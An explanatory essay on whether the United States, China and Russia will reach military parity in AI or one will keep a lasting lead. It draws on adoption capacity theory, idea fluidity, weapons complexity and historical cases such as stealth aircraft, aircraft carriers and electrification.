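# Will the great-power AI race end in military parity or a lasting lead for one side?

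## What parity and a lasting lead would mean

The United States, China and Russia are each building artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces, and researchers and officials disagree about where this competition leads. The three militaries may end up roughly level, may stay unequal for a long time, or one may gain a lead that the others cannot undo. The answer affects ordinary defence planning, since a government that expects rivals to match it within a year will spend differently from one that expects to stay ahead. It matters far more if AI could one day let a single great power dictate to the rest.

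The best-known statement of that last possibility came from President Vladimir Putin on 1 September 2017, when he opened the Russian school year with what Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, calls a "science lesson". Putin told the students that AI offered colossal opportunities and threats that were hard to predict, and that whoever led in it would be "the ruler of the world". He was warning against a lasting lead as much as predicting one. According to AP's *Putin* (2017), he also said that nobody should gain a "monopolist position" in AI, and he offered to share Russia's know-how with other countries.

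American officials now speak of such a lead as a goal. In a memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon has called itself since 2025, described the adoption of military AI as a race in which the United States is already ahead and "speed wins". It ordered every part of the armed forces to become "AI-first". It also judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, the department's accompanying announcement, gave the aim as becoming "the world's undisputed AI-enabled fighting force".

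China's government denies taking part in an AI arms race but plans to develop AI for its armed forces. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper published that November by the State Council Information Office, says that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". The same sentence commits China to advancing its "military intelligence", which here almost certainly means forces equipped with AI, not spying. The paper also accuses "a certain country" of seeking "absolute strategic superiority". Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* notes that the current Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, is the first of Xi Jinping's rule to mention unmanned and intelligent warfare. (The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces.)

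### What armed forces use AI for

Much of military AI is clerical. Drones, satellites and intercepted signals produce more material than analysts can look at, so armies use software to mark the vehicles or buildings in each image and pick out the frames for analysts to check. Project Maven, an American programme, was set up to do this with drone video. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, observes in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that photo software performs the same underlying task when it tags holiday pictures.

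Proposing targets is a short step from sorting. The software combines a sighting with other data, ranks the possible targets and gives the list to an officer, who decides what to strike. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) describes how Ukrainian forces find targets almost in real time by using AI to analyze satellite images, drone video, mobile-phone data and footage from hacked street cameras. American officers call the sequence from finding a target to hitting it the kill chain. The Department of War wants AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to help at every stage.

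Guiding drones is a different job, and a smaller program on board can do much of it. Once the enemy jams its radio link, a remotely piloted drone is of little use unless it can recognise its target and finish the flight alone. The same software removes the need for one pilot per aircraft, which makes it practical to send up a swarm, a large group of drones that coordinate their movements.

Behind the front, staff officers can use AI to compare plans, simulate battles, and work out which units will need fuel or ammunition and when. The most widespread use may be ordinary office work. The Department of War offers commercial models, including Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, to about three million soldiers and civilian employees through a service called GenAI.mil.

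Two further uses of AI, in cyber operations and weapons design, affect the balance of power more directly. In cyber operations, attackers and defenders both use AI to work faster. In the US intelligence chief's annual testimony to Congress, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, Gabbard (2026) gave an example from August 2025, when unnamed attackers used an AI tool to extort money or concessions from governments, health services and religious institutions by threatening their data. She also said AI could help with weapons design. The Pentagon's Open Arsenal project is supposed to turn intelligence about enemy equipment into new weapons "in hours not years", though this is so far only a target.

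Because AI has such varied uses, Horowitz compares it with electricity or the internal combustion engine. It is a general-purpose technology, which improves many activities and is not itself a weapon. Countries' military AI is therefore hard to compare, because analysts have no single thing to count, as they do with warheads or aircraft carriers. A country may be ahead in drone guidance while it trails in cyber operations.

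A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train and run such models. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware, including a foreign army, can run and modify it.

### Leading in models, in forces and in outcomes

Being "ahead in military AI" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

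People who say a country leads in AI may mean that its companies have the best models. This is the easiest lead to measure, because researchers can give the same test to an American and a Chinese model and compare their scores and release dates. They usually express the gap in months.

People who say a country is ahead may mean that its armed forces can do more in practice with AI, which is what "military AI capability" means. This depends only partly on having the best model. In a combative opinion essay, Ferguson lists four things on which military power will depend, nuclear weapons aside: the capacity to manufacture drones, AI and its infrastructure, data to train military systems on, and the political and organisational ability to use them despite resistance from established interests. The January memorandum also acknowledges that adoption matters. It says the department "cannot be working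 off models that are months or years old" and demands that new models reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. If a country's laboratories are six months ahead of a rival's, but its army takes eighteen months longer than the rival's to install a new model, its soldiers will have older tools than the rival's.

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but lost the lead in using it. Because it was the world's best at fighting with battleships, it thought of the carrier mainly as a base for planes that would spot for the battleships' guns. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields and, Horowitz writes, transformed naval warfare.

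Finally, people may mean that AI would let the country win wars, or make threats work, when it otherwise could not. Governments ultimately care about these outcomes, which are the hardest thing to measure short of a war. A lead in models may not produce a lead in outcomes. If one country has the best models in the world and a far stronger conventional army, but its rival has nuclear missiles that would survive an attack, the leader still cannot safely invade. The political scientist James Fearon argues in his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that this would hold even if AI gave one side an enormous economic and military advantage. Not everyone accepts that nuclear deterrence would hold up so well, but the example shows how a country could have the best technology and still be unable to coerce its rival.

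### Four terms and what would count as each

Each term for a possible outcome of the race needs a fixed meaning and some observation that would distinguish that outcome from the others.

| Term | Meaning | What an observer would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | No rival's AI gives it a military advantage large enough to change what it could win or threaten | Realistic war games, and any actual fighting, come out much the same whether or not the difference in AI is counted; no government gives way in a crisis because of another's AI |
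| Lag | The time a follower takes to reach a level the leader has already reached, usually in months | Two dates: when the leader first passed a given test or put a given system into service, and when the follower did |
| Lasting lead | An advantage that survives the rivals' efforts to catch up for a decade or more | The advantage is still there at repeated checks over ten years in which the rivals were seriously trying to close it |
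| Decisive strategic advantage | A lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival, including nuclear-armed ones | Nuclear-armed rivals concede things for which they would otherwise fight, or the holder shows that it can prevent their retaliation |

Parity does not require identical technology. One army may have better software and the other more drones, but they are at parity if neither can use the difference to win a war or make a credible threat. Parity also depends on the kind of war. Two countries might be evenly matched in a long land campaign but badly mismatched in a short fight at sea, where the side with better sensors and faster targeting could sink the other's ships in the first days.

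How large an advantage a lag gives the leader depends on the pace of improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that some useful military ability doubles every *T* months. A leader who is *L* months ahead then has 2^(*L*/*T*) times as much of it as the follower. With a lag of six months and a doubling every two years, the leader is ahead by about 19 per cent, which better training or a few more aircraft might cancel. If the ability doubles every three months, the same lag makes the leader four times as capable. Even a fourfold advantage may matter little where the task has a ceiling. Once both armies can find nearly every tank in a satellite picture, for example, a better model can find few more. A six-month lag could therefore mean parity or a serious disadvantage for the follower.

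One side can lag in AI for years without the other gaining a lasting military lead. A follower might stay six months behind in models throughout the 2030s and never lose the ability to defend itself. Nobody can observe a lasting lead in frontier models yet, because confirming one takes a decade. In the meantime, analysts can observe whether the lag grows or shrinks while the follower spends heavily to close it, and whether the leader gains anything on the battlefield from being first.

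A decisive strategic advantage depends on how large a lead is, and a country can have one without a lasting lead, or the reverse. A country could stay ahead for thirty years, win its smaller wars more easily, and still be unable to force anything on a nuclear-armed rival. A country could also gain a decisive advantage that would last only a few months unless it used that time to stop the others from catching up. Outsiders might misjudge whether anyone has such an advantage, since a country could have the capability and keep quiet, or a government might yield to a rival that was bluffing. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. A concession is therefore good evidence that someone feared a decisive advantage, but weaker evidence that one existed.

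### Two powers and three

Most writing on the subject concerns the United States and China, but a finding about those two does not settle how either compares with Russia. The United States and China could be level while Russia trails both significantly.

Small differences can also add up. Suppose China trails the United States, and Russia trails China, each by a margin too small to change any war between the two. Each pair is at parity, but the combined margin may still be large enough to change what the United States could threaten against Russia. The three countries are therefore at parity only if all three pairs are.

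The holder of a decisive strategic advantage must also be able to overcome both rivals, possibly at once, which would be harder if the rivals helped each other. Gabbard told Congress that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea cooperate selectively and mostly in pairs, and that this could strengthen each of them, though diverging interests limit their cooperation. Even if Russia stayed far behind in building models, it could in principle use Chinese technology to close part of the military gap.

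Analysts hold three main views on how the race will end. Some think AI spreads so quickly, through commerce, published research and copying, that no great power can keep a militarily useful lead for long. Others think the technology will spread faster than the ability to use it, so the powers will stay unequal for many years, but none will be able to dictate to the rest. A third group thinks AI will speed up its own improvement, so a modest early lead could grow into a lasting and perhaps decisive one.

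## The view that AI spreads quickly and levels the great powers

People who expect military parity between the great powers usually argue from the history of technology. Inventions with commercial uses tend to spread quickly between countries, so the first army to use one soon faces rivals that have it too. Purely military inventions spread more slowly. Companies and consumers pay for much of AI's development, so on this reasoning no great power should expect to keep it to itself.

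### How military innovations spread

Michael Horowitz developed this reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, using what he calls adoption capacity theory. He defines a military innovation as a significant change in how an armed force organises and fights, whether or not it involves a new machine. How fast an innovation spreads, and whom it helps, depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The cost depends on the price of each piece of hardware and on whether the underlying technology is sold commercially. The organisational change is hard if the innovation disrupts what the force regards as its main task, or lowers the standing of the people at the top, such as the fighter pilots who dominate an air force.

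An expensive innovation favours countries that are already rich and strong, but one that requires reorganisation can hurt them, because a military that believes it is the best in the world finds it hard to justify changing. Aircraft carriers demand both money and reorganisation, and few navies have mastered them. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed, even though it could see how the Americans did it.

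Railways spread very differently. They let nineteenth-century armies gather and move troops far faster than before, so an early lead might have mattered a great deal. But merchants also wanted to ship goods quickly, and their money helped build dense networks in many countries, so no state could keep an advantage in railways for long.

By the middle of the nineteenth century, every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph, none of which Prussia had invented. Prussia gained a large advantage because its army was the first to work out how to combine them, and it beat France in the war that began in 1870. Other armies then reorganised to do the same, so Prussia's lead in method was temporary, but its victory changed the European balance of power until the First World War. An advance that rivals copy quickly can therefore still have lasting consequences if a war comes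 before they are ready.

Horowitz uses stealth aircraft, which are hard for radar to detect, as his example of a technology that rewarded its first owner. Both superpowers worked on stealth, and the United States succeeded first. In an autumn 2025 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are We Ready?* series, he said the lead was so valuable because the technology was expensive and complicated and had no commercial market, so a rival's armed forces had to pay for all the research themselves. But in the 2018 article he had called stealth an outlier, harder to copy than almost any other military technology of the past few centuries. A planner who treats stealth as typical will therefore overestimate how long leads usually last.

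### Two scenarios for military AI

Horowitz did not claim to know in 2018 whether AI would behave more like railways or more like stealth. He described both possibilities.

In Horowitz's dual-use scenario, the AI that matters to armies is closely related to the AI that companies sell. Firms in many countries copy one another for profit, researchers publish their methods, and governments can hire or buy from their own technology companies. AI is also easier to copy because it is mostly software. A Reaper drone flown by an algorithm would look the same from outside as one flown by a remote pilot. Training the algorithm takes a lot of computing power, but running it takes far less. Horowitz expected leads in quality to be short, which would push countries to compete on quantity by building more drones. He compared this with the rivalry over steel, chemicals and electricity around 1900, in which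 half a dozen countries competed and none won outright.

In the other scenario, the most important military uses have no civilian counterpart. Businesses don't need software that coordinates an air and sea battle at machine speed, or drone swarms that rearrange themselves when some of the drones are shot down. Military systems also need protection against jamming, hacking and deception, and building them may depend on classified information. Rivals would have to steal such systems or imitate them from what they could observe, and the first user could gain a substantial advantage.

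Even this slower scenario favours a single leader less than it seems to. Horowitz thought it would shut out most countries and concentrate competition among the leading militaries, such as those of the United States, China and Russia. One of them might still pull ahead for a time. He gave the example of a Chinese army that shifted the balance in the Asia-Pacific because it developed battle-management software sooner than the Americans or was more willing to trust it.

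The outcome could depend on the cost of computing. If that cost keeps falling, any country with a strong technology sector can follow the leaders closely. If the best systems need more computing power than companies in most countries can afford, AI will spread mainly through trade, agreements between governments, and espionage.

Both scenarios now seem to be partly true. The American armed forces use commercial chatbots for office work, and these are about as dual-use as a technology can be. Competition has also made such models cheap. According to the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a recent batch of Chinese models cost roughly a tenth as much to use as their leading American competitors. The same isn't true of software that directs a battle, and a country could match its rivals in chatbots while being well behind in battle software.

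### Idea fluidity and the atom bomb

Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain and research scientist at the Army Cyber Institute, updated the argument in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He attributes AI's rapid spread to "idea fluidity", meaning that the algorithms behind its abilities cross borders through published papers, released models and researchers who change countries. Rivals used to need years or decades to reproduce a military breakthrough, but he argues that in AI they need only months or even weeks.

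Dotterrer contrasts this with the atom bomb. The physics of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for generations, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, because governments could physically deny others the enriched uranium and precision equipment needed to make a bomb. AI also needs materials, chiefly chips, but these are commercial goods made in growing numbers and sold around the world, and he considers American export controls on them porous and politically short-lived. Ideas about AI also spread in more detail than before, since laboratories publish training methods as well as general principles.

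The contrast between AI and nuclear weapons is stronger for small countries than for great powers. Scarce uranium kept most countries from building nuclear weapons, but it only delayed the other great powers. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and China tested one in 1964, nineteen years after. If even the bomb reached all three great powers, AI very probably will too. But a nineteen-year gap is a lasting lead, so the open question is how much shorter the delay will be for AI.

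Dotterrer's evidence that it will be short varies in quality. He notes that the number of AI papers on the main preprint server rose from about 12,500 in 2021 to nearly 45,000 in 2025. That count measures how much researchers publish, but not whether they publish the most valuable methods. He also names three important ideas that spread openly: the transformer (the design behind today's language models), chain-of-thought reasoning (in which a model works through a problem in steps), and training on human feedback. All three were public by 2022, so they are better evidence of how openly the field worked then than of how openly its leading companies work now.

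Cases of actual imitation are more persuasive. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside programmers produced improved versions within weeks. A Google engineer wrote in a memo that also leaked, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI." In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American systems, although the company had much less computing power. DeepSeek had recombined techniques that began in Western research, and other Chinese laboratories built on its work within months.

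One of Dotterrer's three channels may be narrowing. He cites figures showing that leading AI researchers moved between countries less in 2022 than in 2019. This does not protect the American lead, because the share of top researchers working at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 per cent over the same years. Almost half of R1's roughly two hundred authors had studied only in China. A country that trains its own researchers depends less on ideas from abroad and can also reach the same ideas independently.

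If the ideas do leak this easily, a country that races ahead may help its pursuers. An article in Lawfare argues that rivals copy and reverse-engineer AI so quickly that racing "often accelerates competitors rather than leaving them behind". Followers can skip the experiments that failed while the leader was finding out what works.

### Drones and the end of the American technological lead

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reaches a similar conclusion from battlefield evidence. The United States held major leads in stealth and precision-guided weapons in past decades. In *Losing the War of the Future* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), he argues that it will have no such advantage in drones and AI, which are now transforming war. His opening example is the 2026 war with Iran, in which Iran kept striking back despite being far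 weaker.

Horowitz calls the capability behind such cases "precise mass", meaning the ability to strike accurately in large numbers at low cost. Precision guidance is about fifty years old and has spread widely. Combined with commercial manufacturing and some autonomy, it gives almost any country, and some armed groups, a version of what only the richest militaries used to have. In the Red Sea, the Houthi movement from Yemen fired drones costing perhaps $20,000 to $50,000 each at American ships, which shot them down with missiles costing about $2 million each, or forty to a hundred times as much.

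AI also has a levelling effect because it makes up for poor training. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, described this in an early 2025 interview on the podcast ChinaTalk. Drone operators in Ukraine had told him that an elite, highly trained pilot might hit the target 70 to 75 per cent of the time, while an average one managed perhaps 15 to 20 per cent, partly because jamming cut the radio link. With software that recognises the target and steers the last few hundred metres, the rate rose above 80 per cent after about half an hour's training. The people building these systems have reason to exaggerate their performance, but even if the true figure is a good deal lower, such software removes much of a well-trained force's advantage over a hastily raised one.

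These cases show that weaker forces can now inflict heavy losses on stronger ones, but not that the great powers are equal. Parity could still follow if cheap drones make any attack on a prepared defender ruinous, because none of the three could then win much from the others, whoever has the better software. The cases also offer little evidence about frontier models. As Horowitz remarks, nobody needs ChatGPT to launch a precision weapon, and the program that guides a drone to a tank is small and narrow. Forces could become more equal in such programs even with a wide gap in frontier models.

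### What a follower needs besides the idea

A rival that learns how a system works gains the same military capability only if it can also match the computing power, data, factories and organisation behind it. Dotterrer himself makes part of this point when he writes that the recipe may be free but "every organization still needs its own kitchen".

Computing power is where the United States is furthest ahead. *The Myth of the AI Race*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay that otherwise doubts either country can achieve true dominance, puts American firms' share of the world's AI compute at roughly 70 per cent and Chinese firms' share at around 10. Better algorithms offset some of that. Dotterrer estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate a training run that takes seven units of compute today would take one unit in

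log 7 / log 3 ≈ 1.8 years.

A laboratory with a seventh of the leader's compute could therefore repeat today's best training run in about 21 months through better methods alone, and sooner if it also bought more chips or devoted more of its compute to one model.

When better algorithms spread, the leader gets them too, so by the same arithmetic it can still run about seven times as much AI as its rival at any moment. This advantage hardly matters for a drone that carries its own small program, but it might matter a great deal if both sides were using thousands of AI agents to search for weaknesses in each other's networks or to test weapon designs in simulation. Armed forces also need computing power on ships, in aircraft and at forward bases where links to a distant data centre may fail. A large national stock of chips in commercial data centres does not automatically meet that need.

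Data spread less readily than methods. A language model learns largely from text that anyone can collect, but a targeting system has to learn how enemy equipment appears on a particular sensor in the conditions where the system will be used. Joshi describes Western commands helping Ukraine to merge Russian phone records, radio signals, satellite pictures and radar images into one view of the battlefield. An outsider could know the design of such a system and still lack the data it needs.

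The United States may be at a disadvantage in manufacturing. Ukraine's drone makers still relied heavily on Chinese parts when Joshi spoke, and American law restricts the Pentagon's use of Chinese components in its drones. If software quality evens out and countries compete on numbers, as in Horowitz's dual-use scenario, the advantage goes to whichever country can build the most.

Organisation is the hardest of the four to copy, which is why the writers who stress AI's rapid spread stop short of predicting military equality. Horowitz points to the Battle of France in 1940. Britain, France and Germany all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had a new way of using them together. He concluded that even if the United States, China and Russia reached similar levels of basic AI, how they used it would matter most. Dotterrer argues that the engineers who fit a general model to a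 military problem rely on practical knowledge that no paper contains, and that the country that fields new ideas fastest will win the race. Scharre thinks the United States can remain the leading military power if it adapts now, but will otherwise be overtaken.

Dotterrer and Scharre doubt that the United States can keep a long lead in the technology, while Horowitz in 2018 treated rapid spread as only one of two possibilities. None of the three predicts that military power will level out. That would happen only if the great powers also adopted AI about equally well or their different strengths cancelled out. The second is plausible for the United States and China, since the United States has more compute and China has more factories, but it is harder to extend to Russia. Dotterrer's examples of a rival catching up at the frontier are all Chinese, and a country can benefit from open publication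 only to the extent that it has the chips and engineers to use what it reads.

### Whether more advanced AI would change the argument

Horowitz limited his 2018 article to narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, because he expected these to matter most to armed forces over the following two decades. Armies were using general-purpose models well before those two decades had passed. The next step under discussion is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary, but most in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, which Horowitz co-edited, describe a system that can do a wide range of important tasks at least as well as people, with some autonomy.

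In brief remarks on AGI in 2018, he wrote that being first would matter only if it locked in a lead and others could not follow, which he thought unlikely. He has since worked on emerging technologies at the Pentagon and defended the same position at greater length. On ChinaTalk he questioned two assumptions behind the idea that AGI would transform military power. The first is that AGI will arrive at a single moment and bring a sudden jump in ability. He thinks AI may just keep improving, with people still arguing in fifteen years about whether it counts as general. The second is that a technical breakthrough is the same as a government putting it to use. He worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs first but China will adopt them faster.

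By the autumn of 2025 he was calling the competition "a marathon rather than a sprint". He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the commercial rewards for AI are larger than anything a military can offer, so companies will keep overtaking one another and a country that falls behind will have chances to recover. He acknowledged that there is "a real debate" about this. Alex Weisiger, another scholar of international security, takes a similar view in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He accepts that AGI would probably give its developer military advantages, but argues that these are easy to overstate and that being first helps less than one would expect.

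This conclusion is less certain than the one about today's AI. Horowitz infers it from earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the combustion engine, which couldn't do the research that improved them. If AI systems eventually do most of the work of improving AI, a country copying last year's methods might be trying to catch a leader whose progress is speeding up.

The other difficulty comes from adoption capacity theory itself. On ChinaTalk, Horowitz considered what would happen if AGI were like having ten thousand tireless Einsteins at once. They might find materials that make aircraft harder to see on radar, batteries that make laser weapons practical, or sensors that can track submarines, though nobody can say which would come first. Such inventions would be expensive, secret and of interest mainly to armed forces, the combination that made stealth so slow to spread.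 The AI itself could reach every great power within months, while the weapons designed with it stayed with one of them for years.

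## The view that military parity is unlikely or slow

Scholars who doubt that parity is near argue that even if every great power has good AI, each must still build weapons around it and train its forces to fight with them. Both tasks take years, and some countries manage them much better than others, so a military gap can outlast the gap in AI itself. The leader's own forces are also slow to change, so this reasoning does not imply that one country will dominate the rest.

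### Why weapons have become harder to copy

A country that comes late to a technology has what the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called the "advantage of backwardness". It can save on research, avoid the leader's mistakes and spend the savings on a better version. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that this advantage was large around 1900 and has since shrunk because advanced weapons have become more complex.

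A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands by the 1950s, and about 300,000 by the 2010s. Any two parts may interfere with each other, and *n* parts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. An aircraft with 300 parts has about 45,000 pairs, and one with 300,000 parts has about 45 billion. Most of those pairs never interact, but the number of possible faults still grows much faster than the number of parts.

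The parts are also harder to make. In a modern jet engine, an error of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can matter. The F-4 Phantom, an American fighter of 1958, carried about 1,000 lines of software. The F-35 of 2015 carries 5.6 million, and software in such aircraft controls everything from the radar to the oxygen supply. Gilli and Gilli attribute most delays in advanced weapons programmes to software engineering.

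A follower therefore needs an excellent arms industry to use a stolen design. It also needs know-how that a spy can't copy from a contractor's files, because engineers and production teams learn much of what they know through years of practice and never write it down.

Military technology was once easy to imitate, as Germany and Japan showed by catching up with British battleships. HMS Dreadnought, which Britain completed in 1906, carried a uniform set of big guns and made older battleships obsolete. Germany commissioned its first comparable ship in 1909, although it had to widen the canal between the Baltic and the North Sea before such large ships could pass through. Japan's navy consisted mostly of British-built warships in 1905, but by 1912–13, according to Gilli and Gilli, it was commissioning ships larger and faster than Britain's.

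China had a much harder time matching the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Yet it had two advantages imperial Germany lacked, a global market for components and the most extensive cyber espionage of any country. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, and Gilli and Gilli judged that China was still struggling to match American fighters. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) names jet engines and aerospace software as particular weaknesses. Small shortcomings matter a great deal, since even a one-in-a-thousand chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

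The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects to comparing the two because the Dreadnought mostly rearranged existing technology, whereas stealth required new research. Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun ship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. On this view, a fairer modern comparison is with precision-guided weapons, which also recombine existing parts and which China seems to have mastered better than stealth. If so, imitation has not become harder for every kind of weapon. For example, a drone that combines a cheap airframe with target-recognition software would spread more like the Dreadnought than like stealth.

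A trained AI model is software, so a perfect stolen copy performs as well as the original on the same chips, regardless of what the thief's engineers know. The argument about complexity therefore applies mainly to what surrounds the model: the sensors, radio links and aircraft, and the software that connects them. Even there, AI that writes and tests code could ease the software engineering that has caused much of the delay, for followers as well as leaders.

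*Why China Has Already Caught Up With the United States* (Sims, Lee and Lee, 2025) argues that measures of national power should include technologies such as AI and 5G. A country could score very well on such a measure and still be unable to build a first-rate jet engine.

### How long earlier American leads lasted

The length of a past lead depends on the milestone used to measure it. The table below dates nuclear weapons from the first test, stealth aircraft from entry into service, and precision strike from the first wartime launch of long-range cruise missiles with conventional warheads. China has never fired such a missile in war, so its date is the parade at which it first showed one.

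| Capability | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 (4 years later) | October 1964 (19 years later) |
| Hydrogen bomb, two-stage design | November 1952 | November 1955 (3 years later) | June 1967 (nearly 15 years later) |
| Stealth aircraft | October 1983 | December 2020 (37 years later) | 2017 (about 34 years later) |
| Precision strike | January 1991 | October 2015 (nearly 25 years later) | October 2009 (nearly 19 years later) |

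Measured this way, the United States stayed ahead of China for more than a decade in all four technologies, and ahead of Moscow for more than a decade in two. How quickly Moscow caught up depended heavily on its effort. The Soviet Union treated the bomb as a matter of survival and had one in four years. Russia in the 1990s could barely pay its soldiers, so its long delays in stealth and precision strike reflect its budget as much as the difficulty of the technology. A lead over a rival that cannot afford to compete is weak evidence that the lead would survive a serious challenge.

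The dates also mark when a rival first had something comparable, which may be well before it matched the leader in quantity or quality. For example, the American lead in stealth did not end when China's J-20 entered service.

None of these leads let the United States dictate to the other great powers. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949, while the United States was the only country with atom bombs. The United States had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948, and President Truman chose to supply the city by air. Stealth aircraft later helped American forces hit Iraq and Serbia with few losses, but they gave the United States no safe way to attack Russia or China.

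### The aircraft carrier

Britain invented the aircraft carrier but lost its lead, partly because its admirals saw carriers as support for battleships and had little control over the aircraft. The new Royal Air Force took over naval flying in April 1918, five months before Britain completed HMS Argus, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck. The RAF kept control of most naval flying until the late 1930s, so few officers could rise to the top of the navy through aviation. In December 1941 Japan sent six carriers together to attack Pearl Harbor, an operation the British fleet could not have attempted.

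Britain repeated this pattern after the Second World War. Its engineers developed the steam catapult, the angled deck and the mirror that guides pilots as they land. The US Navy adopted all three and used them on a far larger fleet.

Countries that started later needed decades. The Soviet Union commissioned its first carrier able to operate conventional fighters only around 1990. China commissioned its first in September 2012, ninety-four years after Argus. It was rebuilt from an unfinished Soviet hull bought from Ukraine. The Diplomat reported that China's carrier fighter, the J-15, suffered from the same engine troubles as other Chinese aircraft. China's first carrier with catapults entered service in November 2025.

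The ninety-four-year gap makes catching up look harder than it was, because for most of that time China was poor and had no use for a carrier. China took fourteen years to put a carrier into service after buying the hull in 1998, even though it could study decades of American practice before it began. That is still long enough to count as a lasting lead.

The British case is the more worrying for whoever leads in AI. Michael Horowitz's adoption capacity theory explains why a successful force resists reorganising. Even with the best models in the world, an air force that thinks of AI chiefly as an assistant for its pilots may be making the same mistake as the admirals.

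### What electricity did to armed forces

AI has many uses, whereas a carrier is a single weapon, so electricity is a closer comparison. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) traces how electricity changed armed forces between the mid-nineteenth century and the Second World War. Ding and Dafoe call this process a general-purpose military transformation. Such a transformation improves many military activities at once, strengthens the industry that supplies the forces, and takes a very long time.

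Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio and electric firing of guns, rather than the electric weapons people had expected. A publication of 1896 had predicted rays of destruction that would revolutionise war, and the inventor of the Gatling gun thought that a powerful electrical weapon would bring world peace. Dreadnoughts, the most famous weapons of the period, needed electrical communications and range-finding equipment to aim their guns together at long distances. By analogy, Ding and Dafoe expect AI to matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support than in autonomous weapons.

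Industry also benefited, because once each machine in a factory had its own electric motor, managers could lay out the floor for mass production. American factories built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined. A country could likewise gain more from AI that speeds up its shipyards than from AI on board its ships.

Even the leaders were slow to adopt radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs in 1900, but the Royal Navy's global radio network was still patchy in 1914. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on their own ships. Germany's air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938.

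### Why a broad base of skills matters more than being first

Horowitz suggested that commercial AI would narrow the gap between armed forces. Ding and Dafoe reply that an army could not electrify just by buying dynamos. To use electricity widely, it also needed electricians, spare parts and power stations, nearly all of which came from the civilian economy. In the years before the First World War, the US Army paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army also gave up its preferred direct current because commercial utilities had moved to alternating current and separate systems cost too much to maintain.

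Russia lacked that base, and its armed forces couldn't make up for it, though they were sometimes ahead of every other country's. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1904 Russian operators jammed Japanese naval radio in the first demonstration of electronic warfare. The armed forces also paid for research, trained scientists and subsidised electrical firms. But Russia didn't reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until about 1930, and when the First World War cut off imports, its factories couldn't make the missing equipment.

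The consequences became clear at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914. One of the two main Russian armies there had only twenty-five telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the training to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders. Germany won a crushing victory and captured about 100,000 men.

To test whether poverty or bad organisation could explain Russia's trouble with electrification, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, a new technology of the same years with few uses outside war. Russia did much better with submarines. It had eighteen diesel-electric submarines before the war and launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. Its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916–17, compared with fifteen for the British submarines there over the whole war. A fairly small group of specialists could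 run a submarine force, but electrification needed skilled people everywhere.

This comparison covers only one country in one period, and some of the difference may come from the two services rather than the two technologies, since Tannenberg was an army disaster and the submarines belonged to the navy. But it fits well with how battleships spread. Germany, which copied the Dreadnought in about three years, had one of the world's strongest electrical industries. Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own, and its first Dreadnoughts entered service about eight years after the original.

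Ding argues more broadly that a great power rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through more of its industries than its rivals do, and that inventing the technology first matters much less. Rich countries can differ greatly in how widely they adopt a technology. Ding and Dafoe calculate that between 2000 and 2005, decades after the personal computer appeared, the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan, despite Japan's outstanding electronics companies.

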